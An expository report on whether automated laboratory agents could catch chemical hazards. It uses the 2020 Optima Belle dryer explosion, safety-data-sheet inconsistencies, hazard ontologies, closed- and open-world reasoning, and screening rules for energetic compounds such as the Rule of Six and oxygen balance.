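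Work began at about 10 a.m. on 8 December 2020. The powder warmed more slowly than expected, and in the evening a sample contained dark specks. At 8:13 p.m. the workers turned off the steam and stopped the dryer to look for the cause, which they thought was corrosion in two valves. They noticed a strong smell of chlorine when they opened the dryer.

The temperature kept rising with the steam off, reaching 77 °C at 8:37 p.m. and just above 80 °C about an hour later. Acidic gas was reaching the scrubber, which uses an alkaline liquid to clean the exhaust, and the liquid's pH fell from 11.4 to below 7 in less than an hour and a half. Two workers added alkali by hand because the company's environmental permit required a pH above 7, but nobody recognized the falling pH as a sign of decomposition.

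At about 9:40 p.m. the temperature and pressure rose sharply and the dryer exploded. The last recorded temperature was 108 °C. John Mark Gillenwater II, an operator who had gone to turn on the cooling water by hand, died from inhaling the fumes. Metal fragments landed almost half a mile away, and the company put its property damage at $33.1 million.

The explosion came 87 minutes after the workers had turned off the heat, when a check on heater commands could no longer have helped. The powder had not yet reached its planned temperature. Software could have detected that the temperature was rising with the steam off, but the dryer had no alarm for a high or fast-rising temperature.

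### What the data sheets listed and what calorimetry found

Clearon's safety data sheet gave a decomposition temperature of 240 to 250 °C. The entry for hazardous reactions was "Will not occur", although elsewhere the sheet warned that the powder may decompose if heated. A separate product bulletin set a storage limit of 60 °C without giving a reason. Optima Belle's steam could not heat the dryer above about 130 °C, so the company concluded that the powder could not get hot enough to decompose.

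After the explosion, the testing company DEKRA examined the powder by calorimetry, which measures the heat a sample absorbs or releases. In one test, it heated a few milligrams at a steady rate, and decomposition began to release heat at 114 °C. In another, it sealed 3.86 grams in a metal cell and raised the temperature in steps, waiting after each one to see whether the sample would heat itself. Self-heating began at 81.9 °C and accelerated until the cell exploded. From these data, DEKRA estimated that the powder would take 12 minutes to go from about 82 °C to its fastest rate of heating, compared with about 11 minutes in the dryer.

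The decomposition released about 1,080 joules per gram, and industry studies from the 1990s had estimated a self-accelerating decomposition temperature of 45 to 65 °C. Neither figure would exempt the powder from the GHS class of self-reactive substances, although it may belong in another class because it is an oxidizer.

The 240 °C figure may be a real measurement made under different conditions. In a closed vessel, water released from the crystals stays in contact with the powder, and a large, stationary mass holds its heat. Clearon had dried a 5.6-gram sample at 130 °C at atmospheric pressure and included the drying curve in the information it sent to Optima Belle. The figure may also belong to the anhydrous form, as one supplier's sheet indicates. The two forms have different registry numbers, and in the closed-cell test the anhydrous form did not start to heat itself until 117.8 °C.

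CSB compared Clearon's sheet with those of five other suppliers of the same dihydrate, which it did not name.

| Supplier | Decomposition temperature | Storage limit | Other warnings about heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearon | 240–250 °C | none | may decompose if heated |
| B | above 210 °C | 52 °C for 24 hours | heating over 80 °C can start a self-sustaining decomposition |
| C | 240–250 °C | 60 °C | avoid heating above the decomposition temperature |
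| D | 240 °C (anhydrous) | none | may explode in a fire |
| E | "Not applicable" | 40 °C | could decompose after long exposure above 40 °C |
| F | 240–250 °C | 50 °C | avoid heating above the decomposition temperature |

The sheets even conflicted on how to fight a fire. Supplier D recommended dry powder, while Clearon and supplier B warned against dry chemical extinguishers.

### Would a lookup rule have stopped the heating?

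Suppose an agent had run the dryer under the rule "do not heat a substance to within 100 °C of its decomposition temperature without approval". The 100 °C margin is an old rule of thumb in process chemistry, and Optima Belle told the board that its process was designed to stay at least that far below 240 °C.

The agent identifies the powder by its registry number, 51580-86-0, and gets the right form. It then checks the hazard section of Clearon's sheet, which warns that acids release toxic gas but doesn't mention decomposition. Next, it subtracts 100 °C from the lower figure given for the decomposition temperature and gets a limit of 140 °C. The planned temperature is 120 °C, so the step passes. A check for incompatible pairs finds only one chemical in the dryer, unless the programmer included the water that the powder gives off.

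The agent might also consult PubChem, but CSB found that PubChem's entry at the time did not have enough information to indicate the danger. Optima Belle's staff had searched PubChem, CAMEO Chemicals and the American Chemical Society's website, and one staff member told investigators that there "wasn't much information available". The agent would have allowed the heating, as the staff did.

The result depends on which figure the software uses.

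| Figure that the rule uses | Value | Limit with a 100 °C margin | Decision at 120 °C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearon's decomposition temperature | 240 °C | 140 °C | allow |
| Most common decomposition temperature on the six sheets | 240 °C | 140 °C | allow |
| Lowest decomposition temperature on the six sheets | 210 °C | 110 °C | escalate |
| Lowest temperature in any warning about decomposition | 40 °C | below 0 °C | escalate |
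| Start of heat release in the steady-heating test | 114 °C | 14 °C | escalate |

A majority rule fails here, because four of the six suppliers gave 240 °C. Taking the lowest decomposition temperature barely works, because with a margin of 80 °C the limit would have been 130 °C and the agent would have gone ahead. The clearest warnings, from suppliers B and E, were outside the decomposition temperature field, so software would have had to read the whole sheet to find them.

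A rule that the agent escalate any plan exceeding a storage temperature limit would also have worked, if the agent had read the product bulletin or one of the other suppliers' sheets. But chemists often heat chemicals above their storage temperature, so the agent would escalate many ordinary plans. A laboratory could apply the rule only where the storage limit is unexplained, like the 60 °C limit in Clearon's bulletin.

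CSB advises companies not to rely on rules of thumb such as the 100 °C margin, and to use hazard assessment tools and detailed testing where necessary. The margin gave false confidence when applied to the sheet's figure. If it had been applied to the figure from DEKRA's steady-heating test, it would have required approval even at room temperature. That is excessive for a product that is routinely stored and sold, but it would at least have brought in a chemist.

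### Have the records improved?

In July 2023 the board asked the organization that runs PubChem to correct its entry for the dihydrate. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for that request shows that the entry now includes explosion hazards, decomposition data and the accident. The board closed the matter on 9 November 2023. An agent that looked up this compound today would be much more likely to stop. But the correction covers only one compound, and it came only after a death and a federal investigation.

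The supplier, Clearon, took longer to revise its sheet. In June 2022 it removed "Will not occur", lowered the decomposition temperature to 220 °C and added a storage limit of 53 °C. CSB still found the sheet unclear because it did not explain what could happen between 53 and 220 °C. With the new decomposition temperature, the rule with a 100 °C margin gives a limit of exactly 120 °C, so the agent's decision to allow the original plan would depend on whether the programmer had written "at" or "above" the limit.

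The chemical company Solenis, which bought Clearon in 2022, has since revised the sheet again. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2026), the sheet now contains everything the board had asked for, including the energy of decomposition, the reasons for the two temperatures and an explanation of the difference between them. The board accepted the revision on 9 June 2026, five and a half years after the explosion. The request applied only to Clearon, so the board's acceptance doesn't show that the other five suppliers now agree.

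Related chemicals have also kept causing accidents. Bio-Lab, which makes pool chemicals, had two incidents with trichloroisocyanuric acid in 2020, one in Louisiana and one at Conyers in Georgia, where nine people needed medical attention. In September 2024 a large fire at the Conyers site sent chemical smoke over the area, and about 17,000 people had to leave their homes. The company already knew of the general danger, because one of its products had decomposed there before.

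### Missing knowledge and missed knowledge

A hazard record can fail to prevent an accident in two ways. Nobody may have discovered or recorded the hazard (missing knowledge), or someone may have recorded it but the decision-makers did not find it, believe it or act on it (missed knowledge). Better search can help only with missed knowledge.

The 2002 study is the best evidence against blaming accidents mainly on incomplete databases. It suggests that accidents far more often involve known hazards that people missed than unknown hazards. More than 90% of its 167 incidents involved hazards documented in publicly available literature. The investigators had information about causes for only 37 incidents, and they attributed just one to a previously unknown hazard.

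Later accidents fit the pattern. Between the 2002 study and the Optima Belle explosion, CSB investigated 11 incidents involving reactive chemicals that the federal process-safety rules did not cover, and 28 people died in them. In one 2016 incident, sulfuric acid reacted with sodium hypochlorite, the familiar hazard of mixing acid with bleach, and more than 140 people needed medical attention.

The 90% figure probably overstates how much an agent could have found in advance, though. After an accident, investigators know which reaction to look up, while an agent would have to pick out the relevant warning from many irrelevant ones. Some of the literature may also have been written because of the accidents. In 1999, for example, a tank of hydroxylamine exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania and killed five people. The last recorded concentration was 86%, and the paper that the CSB cites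 for explosive decomposition at 85% dates from 2001. The company knew that hydroxylamine was hazardous, but it may not have been able to look up the 85% figure.

The sample also favours known hazards, because it consists of industrial accidents, mostly with chemicals that companies had used in bulk. An agent that makes novel compounds will more often face hazards that nobody has recorded. The one unknown hazard out of 37 is weak evidence about the other 130 incidents, for which the investigators had no information about causes.

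The causes of the 37 incidents roughly indicate how much improved retrieval could help. An incident can have several causes, so the numbers overlap.

| Cause | Incidents out of 37 | Would better retrieval help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to identify the hazard | 9 | often |
| Poor evaluation of the hazard | 16 | sometimes, if someone has published the measurements |
| Poor procedures for storage or handling | 17 | rarely |
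| Poor training | 10 | rarely |
| Previously unknown hazard | 1 | no |

Retrieving hazard data would help most with the nine incidents, about a quarter of the total, in which people failed to identify the hazard. It would help less where people knew of the hazard but misjudged its potential severity, because that depends on the amount, the temperature and the equipment.

In 1999, a shift supervisor at the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for ferrous sulfate, the only chemical he had previously received on the night shift. He sent the driver to the ferrous sulfate tank, where the two chemicals produced hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that killed the driver. Even a perfect database entry for the pair would not have prevented the death, because nobody knew that those two chemicals were being combined. An agent would make the same mistake if its inventory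 were wrong.

Still, software could remove one old reason that known hazards are missed, which is that people get tired of searching or decide a search is not worth the trouble. In the board's survey of nine companies around 2002, five considered computer-based hazard tools "not valuable", and only two used the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet. An agent can consult every source it has access to before every step.

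For Optima Belle, a wider search would probably have been enough. The board's investigators searched the web and found a published estimate that the powder's self-accelerating decomposition could start at 45 °C. They also found a European registration file, from an industry committee to which Clearon belonged, warning that closed metal containers of the compound could explode if heated. An agent that had found these sources would have had figures of 45 °C and 240 °C for what looked like the same property. It would then have needed a rule for choosing between them, and any sensible rule would have required it to ask a chemist.

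The most useful document could not be found through a public search. In 1989 Olin, a previous owner of Clearon's business, had compiled calorimetry data on the dihydrate and described how water vapour affects its decomposition and where the 60 °C storage limit came from. Clearon instead sent Optima Belle a 1968 report on the anhydrous form. Clearon told the board that the 1989 document would have been redundant, but the employee who put the information together said more than a year after the explosion that he knew of no such tests.

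Other companies keep similar data to themselves. One that the board visited for the 2002 study had more than 60,000 reactivity test results. Firms said they did not share such data because of liability, trade secrets and the need for expert interpretation. The board recommended a public database for these results. Without one, an agent outside the company that did the tests has no access to hazards recorded only in that company's files.

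## Can a formal ontology express when a chemical is dangerous?

Hazard records often leave out the conditions under which a hazard occurs. The statement "Heating may cause a fire" gives no temperature, and the data sheet at Optima Belle gave a temperature but not the type of vessel or amount of powder it applied to. An ontology can store such details in a form that software can reason with. Several groups have proposed or built ontologies for laboratory chemistry since 2014. Their value for an agent's safety rules depends on whether they include hazards and how the software treats missing information.

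### What an ontology adds to a table

A table of hazards might list AIBN with its registry number and the code H242. A program can look up the code, but the table doesn't connect it to a planned step. An ontology splits information into short statements that each link two things, such as "vial 12 contains AIBN". Developers usually write these statements in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which gives each one an exact logical meaning.

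Some statements concern classes, which are kinds of things, and every member of a class inherits them. A program called a reasoner can then combine statements from different sources. Suppose it has these four:

1. Vial 12 contains AIBN (from the inventory).
2. AIBN is an azo compound (from a chemical database).
3. Every azo compound can decompose when heated (from a chemist).
4. Step 7 heats vial 12 (from the agent's plan).

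The reasoner can infer that step 7 heats something that can decompose, although none of the four sources contains that statement. It would reach the same conclusion for an azo compound that a robot had just made, as long as a person or program had assigned the compound to the right class.

Standard OWL, however, allows no exceptions to inheritance. Many azo dyes are stable at temperatures where AIBN breaks down quickly. If a chemist wrote that every azo compound decomposes at 100 °C and then added a dye that doesn't, the reasoner would report a contradiction rather than let the dye's entry override its family's. A programmer who wants tested compounds to override their families has to implement that outside the logic or weaken the statement about the family. For example, the rule "Every azo compound needs a stability record before heating" can safely apply to both the dye and AIBN.

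### Hazards as dispositions

Philosophers call a capacity that shows itself only in certain circumstances a "disposition". A glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf, and salt is soluble even in a dry jar. Chemical hazards are also dispositions. Anhydrous aluminium chloride can sit in a sealed bottle without reacting, but it reacts violently if water gets in.

The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), an international standard that many scientific ontologies build on, has a class for dispositions. In BFO, a thing has a disposition because of its physical makeup, and it can keep the disposition for its whole existence without ever showing it. A small schema for chemical hazards needs five kinds of link:

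- a substance has a disposition;
- a trigger, which is an event, sets the disposition off;
- the disposition depends on conditions that hold at the time;
- the disposition shows itself in a process, such as decomposition;
- the process can cause a harm.

The table fills in this schema for three chemicals.

| Substance | Disposition | Trigger | Condition | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIBN, dry powder | to decompose and heat itself | warming to about 50 °C | 50-kilogram package | fire |
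| Dimethyl sulfoxide | to give off vapour that ignites | spark or flame | liquid above about 89 °C, in air | fire |
| Bleach | to release chlorine | contact with an acid | poorly ventilated space | poisoning |

Heat is the trigger for AIBN but a condition for dimethyl sulfoxide. The distinction is partly practical, since a trigger is the change that sets off the process and conditions are whatever was already in place. An agent has to check both, because its actions can supply either. If it heats dimethyl sulfoxide to 110 °C in an open vessel, the vapor may not ignite until a relay sparks nearby.

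The disposition also needs its conditions because almost any organic compound decomposes if it gets hot enough. "Can decompose when heated" is as true of table sugar as of AIBN, so a rule that used the disposition without a temperature would stop the agent from heating nearly any organic compound.

An OWL relation links only two things at a time, so the schema usually gives the disposition its own entry, with separate links to the substance, the trigger and the conditions. If one entry for AIBN listed two temperatures and two package sizes, software couldn't tell which temperature belonged to which package, so each combination needs a separate entry. The link between disposition and process must also be conditional. If the disposition shows itself, the process is a runaway decomposition, but most samples of AIBN are used in polymerizations instead.

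The schema can also describe some hazards that a table of pairs misses. For example, if calcium carbide is stored near copper, moist air turns the carbide into acetylene. The schema represents acetylene as the product of that process, with its own disposition to form an explosive compound on contact with copper. Software can follow the links from carbide to acetylene to the explosive compound, but only if someone has recorded both reactions and the inventory lists the copper.

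Risk needs different treatment from hazard, though ontology developers disagree about how to classify it. Donato and Barton (2025) argue in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* that risk is a role, against a similar view that it is a disposition. In BFO, a thing has a role because of its circumstances and can lose it without changing physically. This fits risk, since moving a drum of AIBN from a hot warehouse to a cold store lowers the risk without changing the powder. For an agent, hazards therefore belong in the substance's record, while software should work out the risk from each plan.

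Harm also requires something that can be harmed. The Industrial Ontologies Foundry covers this with a separate class, *hazardous situation*, which it defines as a process in which people, property or an environment are exposed to a potential source of harm. A robot heating AIBN in an empty laboratory would still count, because the building is exposed.

### Safety ontologies since 2014

The American Chemical Society's divisions for chemical safety and chemical information set out to build a chemical safety ontology in 2014, and the Royal Society of Chemistry held a workshop on it in Cambridge that November. Ralph Stuart, a university chemical hygiene officer, explains the reasons for the project in *Organizing Chemical Information to Support Lab Safety*. He points out that the GHS assumes clearly identified chemicals used in well-defined ways, while in a laboratory the concentrations, quantities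 and even identities of the materials change as the work proceeds. He cites an explosion at Texas Tech University as evidence that a chemical's name and past experience with it aren't enough to predict whether it will explode, because the quantity matters too.

The plan combined an ontology with a process in which experts would review information and tag it with the ontology's terms. Stuart expected that some human judgement would always be needed, because safety work deals with outcomes nobody predicted. His paper describes the concept but contains no test of it.

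A reader's comment on the paper shows that such an ontology would have to handle advice that depends on a chemical's form. Bob Belford, who taught chemistry, used to ask students whether to induce vomiting in a child who had swallowed potassium permanganate. The data sheet for the solid advised against it, but a student found a sheet for the solution that recommended it. A table with one row for potassium permanganate would have to drop one of these answers. An ontology could link one answer to the solid and the other to the solution, but it couldn't determine whether either was good medical advice.

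Work on safety terminology continued at a 2016 workshop at the University of Maryland, whose participants included Stuart and PubChem's Evan Bolton. McEwen's *Modeling Terminology for Chemical Safety* presents a model close to the schema above. In this model, recognizing a hazard means identifying a "chemical disposition" and a process, and assessing the risk means adding the conditions. The model draws on incident text from sources such as PubChem's page on nitric acid. One line on that page describes phosphine gas igniting when someone drips fuming nitric acid into it. The model separates the substances (phosphine and nitric acid), the operation (dripping) and the outcome (ignition). McEwen also lists five questions that the model should help answer, including what happens when one substance meets another under a particular condition. An agent would need to ask that question before adding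 a reagent. The presentation reports no measurements of how well the model helps answer any of the five.

*Towards a Pattern-Based Ontology for Chemical Laboratory Procedures* (2018) describes an ontology that combines many of the same elements. It covers chemical properties, states, conditions and actions, along with the associated hazard classifications. "Pattern-based" means that developers assemble the ontology from small reusable models. It was developed because written laboratory procedures don't always flag incompatible ingredients.

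At a Cambridge University research centre in Singapore, Rihm, Tan and colleagues (2024, *The Digital Lab Manager*) attached radio tags to bottles of chemicals that could be used to make explosives. An antenna outside the storage cabinet registers when someone takes a bottle out. If the bottle doesn't come back in time, software alerts the laboratory manager by e-mail or phone app, depending on the hazard level of the contents. The software can do this because the ontology links the tag to the bottle, the bottle to its contents, and the contents to a hazard statement.

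The team's example is potassium nitrate with the hazard statement H315, "Causes skin irritation". Suppliers commonly classify potassium nitrate as an oxidizer (H272), the hazard that makes the bottle worth tracking. The full record may well include H272. If it had only H315, the software would underestimate the hazard even if every link from the tag to the manager worked correctly. Rihm and colleagues give no error rate for the alerts, though they note that liquids may interfere with the radio signal.

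The hazard statements come from OntoSpecies, an ontology of chemical species that includes GHS classifications. Adam Bick, a safety practitioner, complains that ontologies of this kind stop at the classification. A record can correctly identify a Category 1 flammable liquid without linking to the rules on storing, shipping or disposing of it. *The Compliance Routing Problem* (Bick, 2026) therefore proposes an ontology for American safety law that looks up legal duties by type of hazard, action and conditions. Its nine worked scenarios illustrate the ontology more than they test it, because Bick wrote both. Agents need such links too, and someone has to write them, because a classification alone doesn't specify what is forbidden during heating, mixing or disposal.

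### WeChemSyn and the definition of "heat"

The Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM) in Germany has built an ontology for the steps of a synthesis. Procedures written for people contain phrases such as "overnight" and "slow addition", which BAM (2026) calls insufficient for automated laboratories. *WeChemSynOntology* (Schilling, Bresch and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 26 classes of action, such as add, stir, heat and filter. An earlier project found that the same 26 actions could describe procedures from more than 1.5 million patents.

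The ontology distinguishes steps that follow each other from steps that happen together. A safety rule needs this distinction because adding a reagent while heating can be much more or much less dangerous than adding it before heating. Schilling and colleagues report that language models sometimes get it wrong when converting written procedures, and a user then has to correct the result by hand. The ontology also keeps the temperature setting of a heating step separate from the temperature of the sample. An agent that stored only the setting would have no record that a mixture was getting hotter than planned.

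WeChemSyn shows how much can depend on one definition. A process counts as "heat" if it meets three requirements:

- it carries out a heating or heat-treatment function;
- a temperature takes part in it;
- a device such as a heated stirrer takes part in it.

This class covers only heating by a device, so a safety rule that used it would miss a mixture that warms itself by reacting. The definition is sensible for recording recipes, where "heat" is an instruction. A safety rule would need a broader class, such as any process in which the temperature of the contents rises.

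Schilling and colleagues describe the requirements as three equivalence statements that apply jointly. In OWL, however, each of three separate equivalence statements would be sufficient alone, so a reasoner would classify any process with a temperature as heating, even cooling a flask in ice. A developer has to combine all three in one statement to make them apply jointly.

The BAM team exported seven nanoparticle syntheses and ran five example queries on them, for instance to find centrifugation times and the chemicals needed for copper oxide particles. The queries worked, but the team ran no benchmark. The paper describes no hazard classes, but it suggests using queries about chemicals and amounts to track toxic materials, which would require linking each chemical to an external hazard record.

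### Tools that reject invalid records

An agent can ignore an ontology that it only reads. Zhou, Butler and colleagues, from the same Cambridge group as the bottle-tracking work, tried to prevent this by making the ontology part of the agent's tools (*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, 2026).

A language model reads the ontology and writes a set of functions from it, such as one that creates a temperature record. A second language model then reads chemistry papers and builds structured records of the syntheses. It can create or change a record only by calling the functions, which check each request against the ontology. In one example, a paper gives a temperature of 120 C, and the model submits the unit as "C". The function rejects this and returns the permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The model resubmits the unit as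 "degree Celsius", and the function saves the record.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules, and compared its records with 6,705 items that people had annotated. The system's overall F1 score was 0.826. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of recorded items that are correct with the share of true items that the system found. They also ran the system without feedback from the checks to measure how much the checks contributed.

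| Type of information | F1 with feedback | F1 without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthesis steps | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Reaction chemicals | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Building units of the cages | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Characterization data | 0.788 | 0.788 |

The feedback made a large difference for synthesis steps, mostly because the model left out less. Synthesis steps have many fields and a fixed order, so a function can check a lot, such as whether a step has a temperature. The feedback made almost no difference for the other types, since a function can't detect that the model has overlooked a chemical in the paper.

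The result for chemicals matters most for safety. Everything the system recorded about them was correct, but it missed 282 of 675 items, or 42%. If an agent took its list of reagents from such records and missed each chemical with that probability, independently of the others, both members of a dangerous pair would be on the list only about 34% of the time (0.582²). A compatibility check can't flag a pair if one member is missing from the list.

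The checks also miss some errors. Of the 6,414 items that the system recorded, 999 (16%) didn't match the annotations, although they had all passed through the functions and had the right form. None of the four types of information was about hazards, and the system reads papers rather than plans for a robot. But the method could be applied to hazards quite directly. The system already links chemicals to OntoSpecies, which includes GHS classifications, and a developer could write a heating function that checks them.

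| Project | What it provides | Hazards included? | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical safety ontology, 2014 | plan for a shared vocabulary | yes | none, concept only |
| Safety terminology model, 2016–17 | model of incidents, five core questions | yes, as dispositions | no results reported |
| Pattern-based ontology, 2018 | model of laboratory procedures | yes, hazard classifications | no results in the abstract |
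| Bottle tracking, 2024 | alerts about missing bottles | yes, hazard statements | no error rate for alerts |
| WeChemSyn, 2026 | 26 classes of laboratory action | none described | seven syntheses, five queries |
| Ontology-to-tools compilation, 2026 | functions that check an agent's records | not among the types tested | F1 of 0.826 on 30 papers |

### When a blank means "no"

Suppose a robot has just made compound X, and X's record contains only its structure. The agent plans to heat X to 70 °C, subject to this rule: "The agent may heat a substance without approval only if the substance is not self-reactive." Whether the agent may heat X without approval depends on how the software treats statements that are missing from the record.

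Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the records don't state is false. People read a railway timetable this way. If it lists no train at 3:15, there is no train at 3:15, because the railway lists all its trains. Most database queries work like this too. For compound X, the software would proceed as follows:

1. It searches for the statement "X is self-reactive" and finds nothing.
2. It treats the statement as false.
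3. It concludes that X is not self-reactive.
4. It permits the heating.

Under the open-world assumption, whatever the records neither state nor imply is unknown. OWL uses this assumption, because its designers expected information to be scattered across many sources, none of them complete. The steps are now different:

1. The reasoner tries to prove that X is self-reactive and fails.
2. It tries to prove that X is not self-reactive and also fails.
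3. It leaves the question open.
4. The rule's requirement isn't met, so the agent gets no permission to heat X.

The two assumptions give different results only for the empty record.

| Record | Closed world | Open world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reactive | no permission | no permission |
| Tested and below the criteria | permission | permission |
| Empty | permission | unknown, so no permission |

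Under the closed-world assumption, an unclassified compound is treated like one that was tested and did not meet the hazard criteria. The open-world assumption distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do when the result is unknown.

Using OWL doesn't guarantee this protection, because the wording of a rule can remove it. Suppose the rule is "Do not heat a self-reactive substance without approval." The reasoner can't prove that X is self-reactive, so it can't prove that the ban applies. If the agent may do anything it can't prove is banned, it will heat X, even though the ontology correctly left the question open. The protection works only if the rule requires evidence that a substance is not self-reactive before the agent may heat it without approval.

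A query can also undo the protection. WeChemSyn and the Cambridge system both use the query language SPARQL, which can return every substance for which there is no statement that it is self-reactive. The list would include X along with everything that passed a test. A programmer who labelled the list "safe to heat" would be making the closed-world assumption again, even though the ontology had not changed.

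The closed-world assumption is still useful in other parts of an agent's software. If a well is not on the approved list, the agent should treat it as not approved. This is safe because a missing entry blocks the action. The assumption becomes dangerous when a missing entry permits an action, so programmers should decide for each field whether to use it.

### Making a field compulsory

Stating in OWL that every substance has a decomposition temperature wouldn't prevent empty records. If a record lacked a decomposition temperature, the reasoner would infer that the substance has one that nobody has recorded, and it would report no error.

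Validation rules do what is needed here, because they check the data that are actually present. The standard language for them is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. A SHACL rule specifies which records it applies to and what each must contain, including the minimum number of values for a field. If the minimum is one and the field is empty, the validator reports a violation and identifies the record. For a heating step, the rules could require the following for each substance in the vessel:

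- one stability status, which must be "self-reactive", "below the criteria" or "unclassified";
- for "below the criteria", a link to the test or assessment, with the form of the substance;
- for "below the criteria", the highest temperature at which the test found no decomposition.

Compound X fails this validation because its status is blank. Someone can fix the record by entering "unclassified", which is accurate and gives the heating rule a definite value to check. The record is then valid, but X still can't be heated without approval. The third requirement gives the software a temperature to compare with the planned one, because a substance that falls below the criteria may not be stable in a hot reaction.

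Schilling and colleagues consider SHACL a promising future addition to WeChemSyn because software could then validate a workflow before running it. In their example, the software checks that a container has room for a chemical before the robot adds it. Developers can write such rules with a language model's help. Bick cites a system by Zhang and colleagues that translates Chinese building codes into SHACL with human review and 95.8% accuracy. If that figure is the share of rules translated correctly, about one rule in 24 would be wrong, so a chemist would still have to read each one.

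Making a field compulsory creates pressure to fill it, even when the information is missing. WeChemSyn's workflow editor fills gaps with default values, such as 16 hours for "overnight" and 300 revolutions per minute when a procedure gives no stirring speed. Defaults are reasonable for stirring, but if a developer made "below the criteria" the default for stability, every record would pass, which would be worse than having no validation. A language model that receives a "missing field" error may also supply a plausible value. Zhou and colleagues instruct their model to use only information from the paper, but an instruction is weaker than a check. A laboratory could let the agent enter "unclassified" and reserve "below the criteria" for a person or a trusted database.

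### Can structure make up for missing facts?

An obvious objection is that formal structure can't supply missing facts, such as the stability of compound X, which nobody has measured. The potassium nitrate example and the 16% of wrong items in the Cambridge test support this objection, since well-formed records can still be incomplete or false.

The objection holds for measurements but is too strong for conclusions. A reasoner can derive that step 7 heats an azo compound even if nobody has written that down. A chemist might have missed it because the inventory and the plan were in different systems. The conclusion is new information about the plan, although it is only as reliable as the statements it came from.

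Defenders of ontologies can also reply that an ontology's structure shows which facts are missing. This helps an agent, because a plan that lacks a required fact fails validation and goes to a person for review instead of being silently permitted. But if a laboratory required a measured decomposition temperature for every substance in every step, most plans would fail and people would soon switch validation off. The requirement should therefore depend on the step. It is justified for heating a litre of an unfamiliar compound, but usually not for pipetting a drop of it at room temperature.

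An ordinary database table can provide the same benefit if it has a compulsory column with the same three values, which a competent programmer could add in an afternoon. For a laboratory with 500 reagents and one rule about heating, the table is probably the better choice, especially since Schilling and colleagues acknowledge that ontologies have a steep learning curve. The case for an ontology is stronger when hazards depend on several conditions, when one reaction's product creates the next hazard, or when the laboratory wants to combine records from many sources.

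Compound X stays "unclassified" in both the table and the ontology unless someone tests it or estimates its hazards from its structure.

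## How can the hazards of an untested compound be estimated?

When an agent proposes a compound that nobody has made, it usually has only the structure to work with. Chemists have rules and models for estimating hazards from a structure, some of which only require counting atoms. Screening for instability is especially urgent because even a small amount of an unstable compound can hurt someone. In *Screening Protocol to Identify Potentially Explosive Compounds in Early Stage Development*, Tickner, Gillespie and Hoyle (2015) describe how the drug company AstraZeneca looks for explosives among the compounds it makes. They warn that one gram of an explosive can seriously injure a person holding it.

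### Counting energetic groups

Explosive organic compounds nearly always contain groups of atoms that release a lot of energy when they break apart, such as azides (three nitrogen atoms in a row), peroxides and nitro groups. A program can search a structure for these groups almost instantly. AstraZeneca also lists groups that are not explosive alone, such as strained rings and acid chlorides, because they make an explosion more likely when the molecule also contains a group such as nitro.

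An energetic group doesn't necessarily make a compound hazardous, because the rest of the molecule dilutes the group's energy. The blood-pressure drug nifedipine, which people take every day, has one nitro group in a fairly large molecule, while TNT has three on a molecule with only seven carbon atoms.

The Rule of Six takes dilution into account by requiring at least six carbon atoms, or other atoms of about the same size, for each energetic group. Stanford University's *Information on Azide Compounds* traces the rule to a 2001 paper on click chemistry by Kolb, Finn and Sharpless. Compounds that satisfy it are only "relatively safe", and only with appropriate controls. The University of Pittsburgh tells its chemists to count every energetic group in the molecule, because their effects are cumulative.

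Azides have a stricter rule, for which Stanford cites a 2005 review by Bräse and colleagues:

(carbon atoms + oxygen atoms) / nitrogen atoms ≥ 3

All the nitrogen atoms count in the ratio, including any outside the azide group. A lower ratio doesn't always rule a compound out, but it limits what a chemist may do with it.

| Ratio of carbon to nitrogen | Stanford's advice |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | isolate and store pure, up to 20 grams |
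| between 1 and 3 | isolate at most 5 grams; store cold, at no more than 1 mole per litre |
| below 1 | never isolate |

### One azide, several answers

Benzyl azide (C₇H₇N₃) has one azide group and seven carbon atoms, so it satisfies the Rule of Six. But its azide ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3, which is below the minimum of 3. An agent that used only the Rule of Six would treat benzyl azide as acceptable, and one that used only the azide ratio would restrict it.

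Oxygen balance is another common screen. It measures whether a molecule contains enough oxygen to burn its own carbon and hydrogen. For x carbon, y hydrogen and z oxygen atoms, OSHA uses this formula:

oxygen balance = −1600 × (2x + y/2 − z) / molecular weight

An oxygen balance of zero means a compound contains exactly enough oxygen to burn completely, and a negative balance means it contains too little. TNT has a balance of −74, and Priestley, Battilocchio and colleagues (2023), in *Correction to "Safety Considerations and Proposed Workflow for Laboratory Scale Chemical Synthesis"*, put most explosives between −100 and +40. OSHA exempts a substance whose explosive groups contain oxygen from its explosives class if the balance is below −200.

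For benzyl azide the formula gives −1600 × 17.5 / 133 = −210, which appears to exempt it. But Priestley and colleagues limit the method to molecules that contain oxygen, and benzyl azide contains none. An azide releases its energy by forming nitrogen gas, which doesn't require oxygen. Software that applied the formula without checking for oxygen would therefore exempt benzyl azide for a reason unrelated to its stability. The formula is also useless without a list of energetic groups, because table sugar has a balance of −112, almost the same as dinitrotoluene, an ingredient of some explosives, at −114.

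The O.R.E.O.S. score combines several of these screens. The letters stand for oxygen balance, Rule of Six, explosive groups, onset temperature of decomposition and scale. In 2023 a PubChem staff member suggested, on the chemical safety mailing list that carried Sullivan's message, that PubChem could compute three of the five inputs and leave two to the user. The staff member also said that people at the Chemical Safety Board advocate the method, but that it was still relatively new. An agent could compute the first three inputs from the compound's structure and take the scale from its own plan. The onset temperature has to be measured, so a compound that nobody has made can't have a complete score.

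A compound's functional groups also allow a rough estimate of the energy it releases when it decomposes. An azide group releases around 200 kilojoules per mole, and one mole of benzyl azide weighs 133 grams, so benzyl azide should release about 1,500 joules per gram, three times the limit for exemption from the explosives class.

| Screen | Benzyl azide | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of energetic groups | one azide | needs further checks |
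| Rule of Six | 7 carbons for 1 group | passes |
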